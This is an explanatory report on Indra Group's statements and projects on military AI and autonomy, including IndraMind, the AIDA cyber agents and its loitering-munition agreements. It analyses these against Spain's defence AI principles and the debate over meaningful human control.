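# Indra Sistemas on military AI, autonomy and human control

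## Indra, its leaders and the degrees of human control

Indra Sistemas, which now trades as Indra Group, is a Spanish technology company. Economía Digital's *Indra a examen* (2026) describes it as the country's largest defence group. It builds radars, secure radios, encryption equipment and command-and-control systems, the software and screens that military staff use to follow events and issue orders. The group also sells air traffic management systems, has bought the satellite operator Hispasat, and is setting up plants to make armoured vehicles. Its executives have spoken in public about autonomy in weapons and about the person who is supposed to stay in charge of them. How far these statements commit Indra depends on who made them and on the meaning of a few terms that people in the field use loosely.

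The company is growing fast, largely on public money. Revenue rose 13% in 2025 to €5.46 billion and net profit rose 57% to €436 million, according to El Cronista. Indra, alone or in consortia, received more than €14 billion of the €30 billion that the government distributed in that year's rearmament plans. In March 2025 its then chairman told a parliamentary committee that the company had 59,000 employees, some 36,000 of them in Spain, according to the journal of Spain's parliament, the Cortes Generales (2025). On 25 November 2026 the present management presented investors with a new plan, Forward2030, which targets more than €12 billion in revenue by 2030 and a workforce of about 56,000, according to Euronews' *Indra busca liderar la Defensa europea y superar los 12.000 millones* (2026). IndraMind, the company's AI platform for security and defence, is to be central to its defence business,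 according to El Español's *El 'milagro de Recasens' en Indra* (2026).

### The state as shareholder

The Spanish state is Indra's largest shareholder, through the Sociedad Estatal de Participaciones Industriales (SEPI), the public holding company for its industrial investments. The agenda of a committee hearing on 9 June 2026, in the journal of the Cortes Generales (2026), lists the stake as 27.99%, well short of a majority. Half of the 14 directors on the board are independent, as Indra announced after its 2026 shareholders' meeting.

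The government holds only a minority stake in Indra but also places orders with it, and the events of spring 2026 are the best evidence of how much influence this combination gives. Ángel Escribano, then executive chairman, was also an owner of Escribano Mechanical & Engineering (EM&E), a family arms manufacturer that held 14.3% of Indra and that Indra was considering buying. In February, Indra published a procedure for handling the conflict of interest, under which four independent directors would give a non-binding opinion and anyone with a stake in the outcome would abstain, according to Bloomberg's *Indra Sets Up Process to Address Conflicts in Deal With Chairman* (2026). The government still opposed the deal. EM&E abandoned it to try to save Escribano's position, El Cronista reported, but the prime minister's office kept up the pressure through SEPI until he resigned. He and his brother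 Javier then sold the family's whole holding, according to Ara's *The Escribano brothers exit Indra's capital* (2026). The June hearing was about the instructions SEPI had given its nominees on the board during these changes.

The government can therefore help to change who speaks for Indra, but this doesn't mean that it approves what they say. The reported quarrel with Escribano concerned a merger, not weapons policy, and it would be a mistake to read an Indra press release as a statement of the Spanish government's views on autonomy.

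### The Future Combat Air System

Indra's most ambitious joint project with the state was the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish programme for a new fighter jet, launched by Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel in 2017. Drones would have flown alongside the jet, linked to it by a highly secure data network called the "combat cloud". Indra was Spain's industrial coordinator. *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) names it as the Spanish lead company and Airbus as the German one. Indra worked on sensors, AI and collaborative combat, according to Economía Digital's *El fracaso del caza europeo hunde a Indra en Bolsa* (2026). This work was closely related to the question of how much each armed drone may do without the pilot when one pilot flies with several of them.

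Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reported for Reuters that two German officials said on 8 June 2026 that Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had agreed to scrap the joint fighter. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault had fought for months over control and specifications, and the two governments wanted rather different aircraft. A European source told Rinke that the remaining systems, including the combat cloud, might continue under the FCAS name, which would let Macron avoid declaring the whole project over. Indra's shares fell by almost 5%. Sprenger reported that the existing contracts would run out within the year, and that Indra was appealing to Madrid to keep funding the expertise that Spanish companies had gained. Besides Indra, the Spanish group includes the local arm of Airbus Defence and Space, Grupo Oesía, GMV, ITP and Sener.

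Spain responded in July with a transition plan worth more than €1 billion. The money is meant to let companies such as Indra and Airbus keep their technical capacity while Spain negotiates a possible new fighter with Germany, according to Pita (2026), in *Defensa lanza un plan de transición de 1.000 millones para la industria*. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, intends to choose a direction by the end of March 2027, as Linnemann (2026) reported in mid-November in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*. Germany could join GCAP, the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme, or pursue a new European project, in which Spain would again count as a certain partner. As of December 2026, Indra leads a group of Spanish companies that have public funding but no agreed aircraft. Company statements from before June that treat FCAS as an active programme describe a plan that its sponsors have since abandoned,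 at least for the jet.

### Who has spoken for the company

Three men have chaired Indra since the start of 2025. Marc Murtra resigned as executive chairman in January 2025, a day after the telecommunications group Telefónica appointed him to the same position there. Indra's board replaced him with Ángel Escribano at the same session and gave Escribano the same executive powers, according to the company release in Mediabanco's *Ángel Escribano, nombrado nuevo presidente ejecutivo de Indra Group* (2025). José Vicente de los Mozos remained chief executive and ran operations. Escribano's family firm makes remote-controlled weapon stations, electro-optical systems and guidance kits for munitions, and he told parliament in 2025 that he had worked for 35 years, all of them in defence.

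Escribano stepped down on 1 April 2026, according to The Corner's *Escribano sells 14.3% stake in Indra for €1.322 billion*. His successor is Ángel Simón, formerly of the investment company CriteriaCaixa. Josep Maria Recasens, who came from the carmaker Renault, succeeded De los Mozos as chief executive in mid-June, according to Granda (2026), *Comienza la era Recasens en Indra*. The shareholders ratified both men, Simón as non-executive chairman. Murtra and Escribano held executive powers when they spoke as chairman, but Simón does not, so Recasens is the better source for the company's current intentions.

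The layer below changed on 29 September 2026. Indra informed the stock market regulator that it had ended the contracts of five senior executives, whose posts are listed in Libre Mercado's *Indra ajusta cuentas y prescinde de la cúpula directiva* (2026):

- Manuel Ausaverri, strategy
- Manuel Escalante, technology
- Antonio Mora, organisation
- Juan Pedro Rodríguez, international business
- Miguel Ángel Panduro, head of Indra Space

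Economía Digital's *Cambios en la cúpula de Indra* (2026) lists the same five names. Indra also merged its defence and space divisions under Juan Ramón Hernández, as *Simón da un vuelco a la cúpula de Indra* (Granda, 2026) confirms. Frank Torres moved from the land vehicles business to become chief operating officer. Recasens took interim charge of a new directorate for strategy, technology and products while the company looked outside for a permanent head.

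The departures of Escalante and Ausaverri matter most, because executives in charge of technology and strategy would be expected to talk about AI. Anything either man said before that date is good evidence of what Indra's management thought at the time, but weaker evidence of what the company thinks now, and weaker still where Recasens has said nothing on the point.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

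An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A missile that steers itself towards an aircraft the pilot has picked out is not autonomous in this sense, however sophisticated its steering, because the pilot selected the target. A decision-support system is at the other end of the range. It is software that analyses data and recommends actions but does not carry them out.

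Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the specific action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the system acts and no one can approve or stop the specific action. A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon system, though a supervised one, because it can attack without further human input.

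Meaningful human control is a standard for how much a person must know about a weapon's use of force, and how much time and power they must have to intervene. The right level is disputed, including among the states that discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty.

A hypothetical case involving a loitering munition illustrates the differences. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until an operator directs it, or it directs itself, into a target. Indra has signed agreements on weapons of this class. The case can begin the same way under every arrangement. A crew launches the munition towards a valley 20 kilometres away. After 15 minutes its camera picks up a vehicle on a farm track, and the onboard software labels the vehicle an armoured personnel carrier with a confidence score of 85%.

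Suppose first that the operator is in the loop. The label appears on her screen over live video while the munition keeps circling. She looks for red cross markings, people walking beside the track, or a farmhouse inside the blast radius. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and at this point she can apply those rules to this vehicle. The munition does not attack unless she approves. If jamming cuts the radio link before then, it keeps circling, flies to a recovery point, or ditches somewhere its crew chose beforehand.

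The harder cases arise after the operator has approved a strike. Suppose the munition is in its dive, ten seconds from impact, when the link fails and a school bus comes round the bend. She did decide to strike the vehicle, but she can no longer reverse that decision. Or suppose the carrier drives behind a barn, and the software loses it and fixes on a similar vehicle that comes out on the far side. For those few seconds, a weapon with a human in the loop has selected its own target, which nobody approved.

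When the operator is on the loop, the same label appears with a countdown of, say, 15 seconds and an abort button, and the munition attacks if she does nothing. She may have the same video as before and look for the same things, but hesitating used to spare the vehicle, and now the munition will destroy it unless she aborts in time. Her control then depends on how the designers handle loss of the radio link. If the munition calls off the attack whenever it stops receiving a signal from the ground station, she remains on the loop, but any competent jammer can disable the weapon. If the countdown continues, losing the link moves her out of the loop, even though neither the weapon nor its marketing description has changed. The second design is militarily tempting because jamming is one of the main arguments for putting the targeting software on board.

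If the human is out of the loop from the start, the operator makes her decisions before launch. She sets the boundaries of the valley, a time window of perhaps 40 minutes and the class of target, armoured vehicles. The munition then attacks the first object its software classifies as an armoured vehicle. Losing the link makes no difference because nobody was going to use it. Her decisions may have been careful, and they may even have been sufficient if the valley is empty of civilians and only one army has vehicles there. But she made them about a class of target and an area, without ever seeing the farm track.

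In the final arrangement, the drone carries no warhead. It sends its label to a command post as a recommendation, and an officer decides whether to order an artillery strike. This is decision support, and in principle it leaves more to a person than any of the other arrangements. Whether it does so in practice depends on how many recommendations the officer receives. With four an hour, he can ask for a second sensor or telephone a patrol. With sixty, he has a minute for each, and if he has only the picture selected by the software, his approval adds little to its label.

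In every one of these versions, a spokesman could truthfully say that the human decides, whether an operator approves the strike, lets a countdown run out or draws a box on a map 40 minutes before the attack, or an overloaded officer makes sixty decisions an hour. The order from "in" to "out" of the loop also doesn't reliably rank the arrangements by how much control a person has. An operator in the loop with five seconds and a blurred thermal image may understand less of what she is doing than a supervisor on the loop with two minutes, clear video and an abort signal that the enemy cannot easily jam. Agreeing to keep a human in the loop therefore does not settle the argument over meaningful human control. A company's assurance is informative when it specifies what the person approves, what she can see, how long she has, and what the weapon does if it loses contact with her.

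## What Indra's executives and projects say about autonomy

In April 2024, about a year before Indra presented IndraMind, Sergio Sánchez Benítez, the company's director of institutional relations, published an essay on who should control military AI. He had a degree in philosophy and had worked in the defence minister's office and as an adviser to the head of the CNI, Spain's intelligence service. In *Juegos de no-guerra* ("Non-war games"), Sánchez Benítez (2024) concluded that human control of AI in security and defence is an obligation, and that the armed forces and security forces should exercise it under democratic political direction. The essay appeared under his own name in the journal *Tribuna Norteamericana*, so it is evidence of what one senior executive thought and doesn't commit the company.

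Sánchez Benítez begins his argument with deterrence. He borrows the term "non-war" from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard to describe a situation in which the great powers are paralysed by their own strength and others exploit this through blackmail and hostage-taking. He argues that technology makes this situation more dangerous, because destructive tools get cheaper and spread to more adversaries, and everyone then needs newer tools to counter them. He nevertheless opposes halting innovation in the military field alone. In his view, a halt would give an advantage to those who want to destabilise democracies, and it would fail anyway because many of the technologies come from civilian industry.

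He then sets out three paradoxes named after fiction and offers human control as the answer to all of them. In the "Groundhog Day" paradox, weapons become so destructive that states rule out their use almost at once, and democracies that try to live by their values risk being trapped by their own restraint. "Speedy's dilemma" refers to the robot in Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", which gets stuck in a circle while trying to obey the laws of robotics. Sánchez Benítez argues that no AI will ever have the moral intelligence to solve an ethical problem, so soldiers must keep making the decisions on the battlefield, and AI should serve above all to protect them. "The fatalism of Dr Falken" is named after the disillusioned programmer in the film *WarGames*, who stands for scientists who don't ask what their creations will do.

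Most of the case for human control depends on the argument about Speedy. Its premise, that machines can never have moral intelligence, is asserted without support. The conclusion may not need that premise, because a court can punish an officer for an unlawful strike but cannot punish a program. A more serious difficulty is that the essay leaves unclear what counts as a battlefield decision. Elsewhere in it, he expects unmanned aircraft and ships to form swarms and take "more or less autonomous" decisions in real time. He also endorses Pope Francis's appeal for adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems. An operator who approves each strike makes a battlefield decision, and so does a commander who releases a swarm over a valley and waits. He puts a soldier in charge but does not specify which of these arrangements he means.

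It also relies on "our" armed forces as guarantors, which is of little help once a Spanish company sells a weapon abroad. For other countries, he points to the November 2023 version of the voluntary political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The United States had promoted it, and more than fifty states, including Spain, had joined.

### "Autonomous operations" and a "digital brain"

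A year later, Indra's leaders were talking mostly about speed and automation. In an Indra release in March 2025, Ángel Escribano, then executive chairman, presented IndraMind as the start of "a new era of intelligence for the automation of critical operations". On 13 March he described the platform to parliament's joint committee on national security as command and control for society. According to the journal of the Cortes Generales, he said public authorities would have all their information on a bank of screens, almost at a glance, and could "automate the decisions about operations". His examples were vehicles, fire crews and ambulances, and his opening statement did not apply the phrase to weapons. But he was also selling the platform to the armed forces, and he used the word "operations" for both kinds of customer.

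The unsigned part of the March release focuses more on military uses. In it, Indra says IndraMind could let forces decide and act at a speed "that the opponent is unable to match". The uses it lists include armoured vehicles that identify threats automatically, electronic warfare, radars, anti-drone systems and the combat cloud.

Manuel Rodríguez Cerezo, director of Indra's weapons and ammunition division, spoke on an army forum panel about the robotisation of the battlefield, according to an Indra release of 2 October 2025. He said Ukraine had shown that conflicts are moving "toward robotized engagements, led by drones" (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2025). He presented two versions of the company's Tarsis drone, one that gathers intelligence and designates targets and another that can also carry light weapons against unarmoured targets. He also described VALERO, an aerial vehicle that can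 serve as a decoy or a missile. None of this is a statement about autonomy, since a pilot can steer a robotic drone by radio and still choose its target.

At the same forum, Miguel Ángel de Díez, an Indra adviser on land systems, explained that the company's MTR 5 radar works out where enemy fire came from, supplies data to systems that destroy projectiles in flight, and supports the decision to order counter-fire. Presumably a person gives that order. Interception may have to happen within seconds, and De Díez did not mention whether a person approves each shot. A designer could reasonably give software more autonomy in interception than in counter-fire, because shooting down a shell endangers far fewer people than firing back at a village from which it may have come.

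Indra formally launched IndraMind as a business in the autumn. ASDNews' *Indramind, Indra Group's Sovereign AI to Combat Hybrid Warfare and Protect Citizens* (2025) dates the announcement to 7 November. The new unit had 3,000 staff and a turnover of more than €300 million. José Vicente de los Mozos, then chief executive, named three trends in the security and defence market that Indra had followed: "cognitive superiority", "autonomous operations" and resistance to cyberattack. In the version published by Indra, Ignacio Martínez, who runs IndraMind, called it "a digital brain that enables systems to think, decide, and anticipate" and praised its ability to "operate autonomously in real time". Escribano spoke only of technological sovereignty, meaning that Spain and Europe should not depend on foreign suppliers.

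Martínez's phrase is the boldest that any of these executives used, because it describes systems that make decisions. But it was a launch slogan, and he did not specify which systems or which decisions. His own examples were border surveillance, emergencies and the protection of infrastructure. In January 2026 he discussed the platform again in Atalayar's *Technology has become the best weapon*, where his quoted remarks concern the growing demand for protection. The article's unsigned text, rather than any quote from him, mentions swarms of drones for surveillance and "threat interception", automated responses to cyberattacks, and autonomous agents guarding infrastructure. Interception could mean jamming a hobbyist's drone over an airport or shooting at a crewed aircraft.

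### How IndraMind reaches a conclusion

José Ruiz Cristina, business development director of IndraMind Security, gave a more technical account in May 2026, after a talk on AI in command and control at the conference The Wave. He said in Go Aragón's *José Ruiz Cristina* (2026) that the platform's four main components are ontologies, knowledge graphs, a memory bank and a mesh of agents.

A hypothetical incident at a reservoir shows how these could work together. At two in the morning, a camera records a van near the dam, and a radio sensor picks up a drone's control signal. The ontology defines the kinds of things that exist and how they can be related, such as that vans have owners, drones have operators and dams supply towns. The knowledge graph stores particular vans, drones and dams, and the links between them. The software can use it to infer that someone in this van may be flying the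 drone, and that another van with the same owner stopped outside a power station last week. The memory bank keeps the results of earlier incidents, perhaps two false alarms caused by a surveying firm in spring. The agents are programs that divide up the remaining work. One turns a camera towards the van, another drafts an alert to the police, and a third could send up a patrol drone or jam the signal.

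Ruiz Cristina said that the mesh "reasons and executes specific actions". He also said that the reasoning "must be exposed and validated by humans", which is a clearer requirement than anything Escribano, De los Mozos or Martínez said at the launches. The two remarks are compatible, but how much control people have depends on whether they validate the reasoning before the agents act. An officer is in the loop if she validates the inference about the van before any agent jams the signal, but if she reviews the reasoning the next morning, she is only auditing it after the surveying firm has lost its drone.

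Ruiz Cristina said that IndraMind's deductions are not especially brilliant, but that they are fast and draw on a very wide range of information. Those strengths make validation harder than it sounds. An officer who can check a chain of four facts about a van cannot check four hundred before the drone crosses the reservoir, so she must trust a summary or let the drone go. A good interface would reduce the problem by showing her the few links the conclusion depends on, with the false alarms next to them. Ruiz Cristina was discussing police, fire services and public authorities, and did not say whether his rule applies to weapons.

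Jacinto Monge, who heads Indra's American business, was more general when José Antonio Gurpegui interviewed him that same month. Asked whether AI is the defence industry's greatest challenge, he said in Gurpegui (2026), *Entrevista a Jacinto Monge Bravo*, that AI "will not replace people" and that it raises questions of security and responsible use. His assurance about people could refer to jobs as easily as to command. He also described IndraMind as a tool to support decision-making and to automate critical operations, though automating an operation goes well beyond supporting a decision.

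When Indra presented its Forward2030 plan in November 2026, its chairman, Ángel Simón, said the plan would integrate AI into all of the company's processes, as Europa Press' *Indra Group da un salto al futuro y doblará su tamaño* (2026) reported. Chief executive Josep Maria Recasens presented the plan as a way to build a "NextGen" company that delivers its current orders while developing the technology it will need in five to ten years. In the accompanying text, the company promises to commit further to IndraMind for hybrid warfare, in civilian and military settings. Indra plans to develop or launch more than 200 products, 90% of them with AI and 70% with potential for both civilian and military use, and to invest €1 billion of its own money in products and research between 2026 and 2030.

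The 90% figure doesn't measure how many products will act without approval, since AI in a radar may only separate birds from drones. But it means Indra's engineers will have to decide what the operator sees and approves in most of the catalogue, and they will have to do so quickly if development cycles become up to three times faster, as the plan intends.

### Cyber agents in AIDA

The strongest language about reducing the human role concerns AIDA (Artificial Intelligence Deployable Agent), a cyber defence project. It has a budget of €32 million from the European Defence Fund, the EU's fund for joint military research, and involves 28 organisations from 15 countries. They are building an environment in which armed forces can train, test and deploy software agents that defend military networks. Indra wrote in unsigned text that the agents should be capable of "reducing the need for human intervention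 in cyberspace" and of shortening decision times.

Indra leads the platform that deploys, monitors and recovers the agents, and is using IndraMind to do so. It will also connect the agents to command-and-control processes and run a demonstration in Spain for the armed forces' cyberspace combat system. The military reasoning, according to Luis José García de la Iglesia, the company's head of cyberdefence, is that warfare has moved from being "network-centric" to "decision-centric". He said the advantage goes to the side that decides faster while slowing the enemy down with dilemmas.

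There is a good case for autonomy here, because malicious software can spread through a network in seconds and a defender who has to wait for an officer to approve each blocked connection will lose. Monitoring and recovery suggest a human on the loop, but the announcement doesn't specify how quickly a supervisor could withdraw the agents or whether some actions need the supervisor's approval first. The division of labour is also unclear. In Indra's English text the agents respond autonomously "and" help the operator to decide, while in Atalayar's *Indra develops core capabilities to manage autonomous AI agents* they respond autonomously "or" by helping the operator.

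Defensive software can also do physical harm. Suppose an agent finds an intruder on a server and disconnects it, as a competent administrator might. If an artillery unit relied on that server for the positions of friendly troops, its information would go out of date and it could fire on them. Indra lists manoeuvre and fire among the combat functions the agents will support, so a designer can't treat the network as separate from the battlefield. It would be sensible to let agents block ordinary connections freely but require approval before they isolate anything a weapon depends on.

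### FaRADAI and the "human-in-the-loop" approach

Indra does use the language of human control when describing FaRADAI, another European Defence Fund project. The project's 38 partners from 13 countries, coordinated by the Greek research centre CERTH, have worked since 2022 on AI that needs few resources, withstands deception and produces explainable results. They presented their findings in Thessaloniki to the European Commission and defence ministry representatives.

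Indra led a pilot that tested how well sensors cope with misleading conditions. The software interprets images taken from the ground, identifies vehicles, people and infrastructure, and analyses how they relate to assess threats. If something unexpected happens, it calculates a new safe route. A company release of 18 August 2026, published by Aviation & Defence Universe (2026), says these functions follow Indra's "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which AI is "an enabler of human decision-making" and people keep the capacity for oversight.

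The claim is believable, but it requires little of Indra. A program that suggests a route is a decision-support system, and the driver still has to turn the wheel. Keeping a human in the loop constrains a machine only if it could otherwise act by itself, and nothing in the description of the pilot suggests that this one could. The release does not attribute the phrase to any executive. The company calls this "the Indra Group's" approach, but it applies the phrase only to these functions and does not promise to follow it in weapons.

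The same release describes a product that brings decision support much closer to the use of force. Indra makes 360-degree vision systems for military vehicles, including goggles that let the crew see through the armour. IndraMind analyses the images in real time, detects people and vehicles, distinguishes friend from foe and estimates the threat to the crew. The gunner still fires, but a gunner under attack who sees the word "foe" over a figure in a doorway may have two seconds to decide, and people under pressure tend to trust a display that is usually right. If the gunner shoots and the figure is a farmer with a shovel, the software has contributed to his death even though a human was in the loop throughout. It would matter a good deal whether the system can display "unknown", and how often it does.

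### Loitering munitions and the authority to strike

Indra signed two agreements on loitering munitions while Escribano was executive chairman. The first was with Arquimea, a Spanish technology company that makes these weapons. Under a memorandum of 18 December 2025, Indra could connect Arquimea's munitions to its combat cloud and to IndraMind, and fit them to its ground vehicles and drones, according to ARQUIMEA (2025). Escribano spoke of combining Spanish companies' capabilities to serve the armed forces faster. His counterpart at Arquimea, Diego Fernández Infante, said the company can make thousands of units a year. Outside the two executives' statements, ARQUIMEA (2025) describes IndraMind as a "cognitive engine" that allows "far more precise and effective decision-making".

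The other agreement is with EDGE, an arms and technology group from Abu Dhabi. Zawya reported that the two companies planned a joint manufacturer of loitering munitions and smart weapons in Spain, subject to the approval of both boards, and that Indra would invest €15–20 million in a drone factory in the province of León. Spain's secretary of state for defence attended the signing. De los Mozos commented on the business, saying that loitering munitions are an attractive and fast-growing segment and that the venture would help Indra become a leading European drone company. The weapons are for Spanish and European programmes, but the partners also want an industry that is ready to export.

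Neither announcement specifies who authorises a strike. This is less surprising for the EDGE venture, which concerns a factory. The Arquimea memorandum matters more for human control because it would connect a lethal weapon to IndraMind, the platform that Martínez called a digital brain. The operator's control would depend on what IndraMind sends through that connection, and "far more precise and effective decision-making" could describe any of three designs. IndraMind might send the operator a better map and leave her to find the target. It might recommend a target, in which case her control would depend on how well she can check the recommendation. Or one of its agents might send the attack command itself. Unless someone had to approve that command first, the munition and the platform together would be an autonomous weapon system, even if the munition on its own was not.

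Indra's executives do not fill this gap in their statements quoted above on IndraMind, drones and the new strategic plan. Neither they nor the project announcements cite any rule on autonomous weapons from the company's human rights policy or sustainability report. The nearest thing to a rule on AI is a passage at the end of the March 2025 release, again not attributed to a named speaker. It says Indra controls how it develops and tests its algorithms so that they comply with regulations and remain traceable in terms of "explainability, ethics and accountability". This is a commitment about engineering, and a company could document how it developed a targeting algorithm and explain the algorithm's output, yet still sell it in a weapon that attacks without human approval.

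This omission does not show whether Indra wants such weapons or has ruled them out. The details may be confidential, or the engineers may not have settled them, since the memorandum was only an agreement to explore. Indra may also regard the authority to strike as a matter for the customer, which would fit Sánchez Benítez's view that armies should exercise control. In that case, the Ministry of Defence would set most of the limits on a munition Indra supplies to Spanish forces.

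## The Ministry of Defence's 2023 AI strategy

The ministry's general rules for AI date from 2023, when the Secretary of State for Defence, whose office also oversees arms procurement, issued Resolution 11197/2023. Its title translates as "Strategy for the development, implementation and use of artificial intelligence in the Ministry of Defence". In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI in its resolution 79/239. *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar y sus implicaciones* (2025), which Spain submitted in reply the following April, summarises the strategy. This section relies on that summary rather than the 2023 text, so it examines wording that Spain chose for diplomats.

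The strategy has four pillars: managing data, building AI infrastructure, research and development, and training, recruiting and keeping skilled staff. The ministry wants to use AI in operations, intelligence, logistics and cybersecurity, and to support decision-making. The strategy is mostly a modernisation plan, and its pillars don't cover who may order an attack. But its scope includes weapons, since "operations" includes fighting, and Spain lists target acquisition among the military activities that AI is already changing.

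### Seven principles and what they require of a supplier

The strategy also contains seven principles addressed to the ministry. They therefore presumably apply to a company only through its contracts, but what each would require is fairly easy to work out. Suppose a company offers the army software that finds vehicles in drone video and proposes them as targets for a loitering munition.

Under the principle of legality, AI applications must comply with national and international law, including international humanitarian law and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Indra can tell the ministry's lawyers how often its software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, and in what light and weather, but it can't promise that every strike will be lawful, because proportionality depends on facts the software doesn't have, such as how much the loss of one vehicle would hurt the enemy.

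The principle of human responsibility and accountability requires every AI system to allow "clear human supervision", so that the ministry can establish who was responsible for what. Spain wants a clear trace of what people did alongside the AI, so the company must keep a log. The log must record, for example, that the software proposed a vehicle as a target at 14:02:10, that the operator opened the video five seconds later, and that she approved the strike four seconds after that. An investigator could then judge whether she had enough time to review the video.

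Intelligibility and traceability mean that "relevant personnel" can understand the application and that auditors can check its methods, sources and procedures. An auditor who has three months needs a different explanation from an operator who has ten seconds, and the company would have to build both. It might also have to give access to training data it considers a trade secret or has licensed.

The principle of reliability and transparency could be the most expensive one for a company like Indra. The ministry wants AI to have explicit, well-defined and limited uses, and to be tested for those uses throughout the system's life. For example, good results on armoured vehicles in open country by day would not qualify software for use in a town at night. Indra sells IndraMind as a single platform for borders, emergencies and the armed forces, and a strict reading of this principle would require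 separate tests for each. Spain also intends to review AI outside its training environment and to measure its behaviour and "permitted deviation" under load, stress and changing scenarios. The summary gives no figure for that deviation.

Governability requires a system to work as designed, with some means of detecting and avoiding unintended consequences and of switching the system off if it behaves in unforeseen or unwanted ways. Nobody can switch off a munition remotely once it has lost its radio link, so Indra would have to make the weapon deactivate itself. But software that has mistaken a tractor for a tank usually won't detect the error. A munition that aborts whenever it loses contact would therefore fit the principle better, although Spain doesn't require one.

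The bias mitigation principle obliges the ministry to take all necessary measures to minimise errors and biased judgements. If the company trained its software mostly on footage from Ukraine, it would need to check whether the error rate rises in the Sahel, where a pickup truck may carry a machine gun or a family. The privacy principle protects personal data from the design stage onwards. It would limit munitions much less than border cameras that store faces and number plates.

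NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, lists six principles: lawfulness, responsibility, traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, the chief of the defence staff, said in 2026 that Spain had "adopted and expanded upon" them, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026) in the ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa. The expansion is modest, as privacy is the only wholly new principle and Spain's other addition is a promise, under reliability, to give all interested parties a general understanding of the applications. López Calderón also said that NATO's principles are mandatory for any system using AI within the Alliance. But neither list requires a person to approve an attack, and a supplier could satisfy all seven of Spain's principles with a well-tested, well-documented munition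 that picks its own targets under supervision.

### Two wordings on human control

In the part of its UN submission on risks, Spain goes further than the principles, but it sets out two different rules. It first promises clear human supervision and a record of human actions, "not delegating the final decision to machines". A page later, it promises human oversight and control in all phases of deployment, so that critical decisions are not "delegated exclusively to AI".

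The word "exclusively" changes the requirement considerably. If a machine may not take the final decision, a person must make the last choice before a strike, and on the natural reading the weapon cannot strike without her approval. If a machine may not take the final decision alone, a person only needs some share in it. A munition with a human on the loop easily meets the second requirement, but it meets the first only if the operator's failure to press the abort button counts as her final decision.

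Both wordings also depend on which decision counts as "final" or "critical". If it is the launch, Spain's submission would permit even a weapon with the human out of the loop. This was probably not the intent, but the submission doesn't define either term.

The difference between supervision and approval is clearest when one person is in charge of several weapons. An operator might have six munitions in the air, two of which find targets within the same ten seconds. If she must approve each strike, the second munition keeps circling while she examines the first target, and the army may lose its chance to hit the second. If she only supervises, the second munition can attack while she is still looking at the first video. This would still satisfy Spain's principle of human responsibility, which requires only that she supervise both munitions.

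A looser rule makes sense for interception and cyber defence, where there may be no time for approval. The ministry could allow supervision alone in those cases and still require approval for attacks that endanger people, but the submission doesn't make this distinction. The mismatch may just be careless drafting, but a company could still cite the looser sentence when offering a supervised munition, and an official could cite the stricter one when refusing it.

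Lieutenant General José María Millán, who heads the ministry's centre for information and communication systems (CESTIC), has described a much firmer limit. In *Conferencia inaugural*, a lecture on AI and defence, he said he had deliberately not discussed lethal autonomous systems because the strategy explicitly excludes them from Spain's arsenal (Millán Martínez, 2025). He is a good source because of his position and his knowledge of the strategy's background, including the ethical study led by the armed forces' centre for higher defence studies. But he neither quoted the exclusion nor defined the systems it covers, and Spain did not mention it in its summary of the strategy for the UN. Just before this remark, he had described swarms of drones that use AI to cooperate in surveillance and attack. If the exclusion covers only weapons that no one can stop, Spain could still adopt a supervised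 swarm.

### Rules still in preparation in 2025

Principles this general need detailed rules, which the ministry was still writing in April 2025. It was drawing up standards and good practices for developing and using military AI. It was also working on a good-practice guide, which "could be the basis" of a document with contributions from the whole ministry, and on having recognised bodies certify AI systems. Spain also said it was "working to ensure" effective human control over critical decisions.

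Meanwhile, ministry staff had been circulating good practices from NATO's Data and AI Review Board, in which Spain takes part, including a toolkit for assessing whether a system meets the six principles. Certification would matter most to a supplier, because a company can call almost any product reliable until an outside body sets a pass mark. In February 2026 the defence staff's AI centre called for common evaluation standards among allies, according to EMAD's *The Defence Staff's Artificial Intelligence Reference Centre has participated in the Third* (2026). This suggests the allies had not yet agreed on such standards, but it doesn't show how far Spain had got with its own guide and certification scheme.

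### The summit in A Coruña

The centre made its appeal at the third summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which Spain's defence and foreign ministries hosted in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026. More than 1,000 people attended. Earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul had produced a "Call to Action" and a plan of action, both of which Spain supports. The defence minister, Margarita Robles, told reporters that AI is crucial in any scenario and that "in these difficult times, the ethical dimension is paramount". She advocated a framework based on ethical values and the pursuit of peace, terms broad enough to allow nearly any division of control between operator and weapon.

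López Calderón was more specific, calling "human in the loop" a "non-negotiable legal and moral requirement" for the Spanish armed forces. The phrase usually means that a person must approve each attack, but he used it for an idea he had just attributed to the Spanish strategy, that people must "always remain ultimately accountable" for what an AI system does. A commander can be accountable for a strike that nobody approved. In the Spanish text, Revista Española de Defensa's *Inteligencia artificial al servicio de la paz* (2026), people remain the "responsables últimas", which can mean that they are in charge as well as answerable for the result. That wording is closer to control but still doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

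In the same speech, López Calderón said he wants AI partly to offset the need for personnel, the resource he considers hardest to acquire. That may make approval harder to insist on, because an army that buys drones for lack of soldiers will also lack people to examine what the drones find. Senior officers from the army, navy and air force were more cautious in a discussion chaired by Millán. They agreed that AI should support decisions and that nobody should treat its recommendations as binding orders.

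Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, rejected the slogan, saying the rule that a human must trigger the weapon is outdated and "no longer true even for conventional weapon systems today", according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted regulations to assign responsibility along the whole chain of command and throughout a weapon's life. If Admiral López Calderón meant accountability, he and van der Vlugt disagree mainly about terminology.

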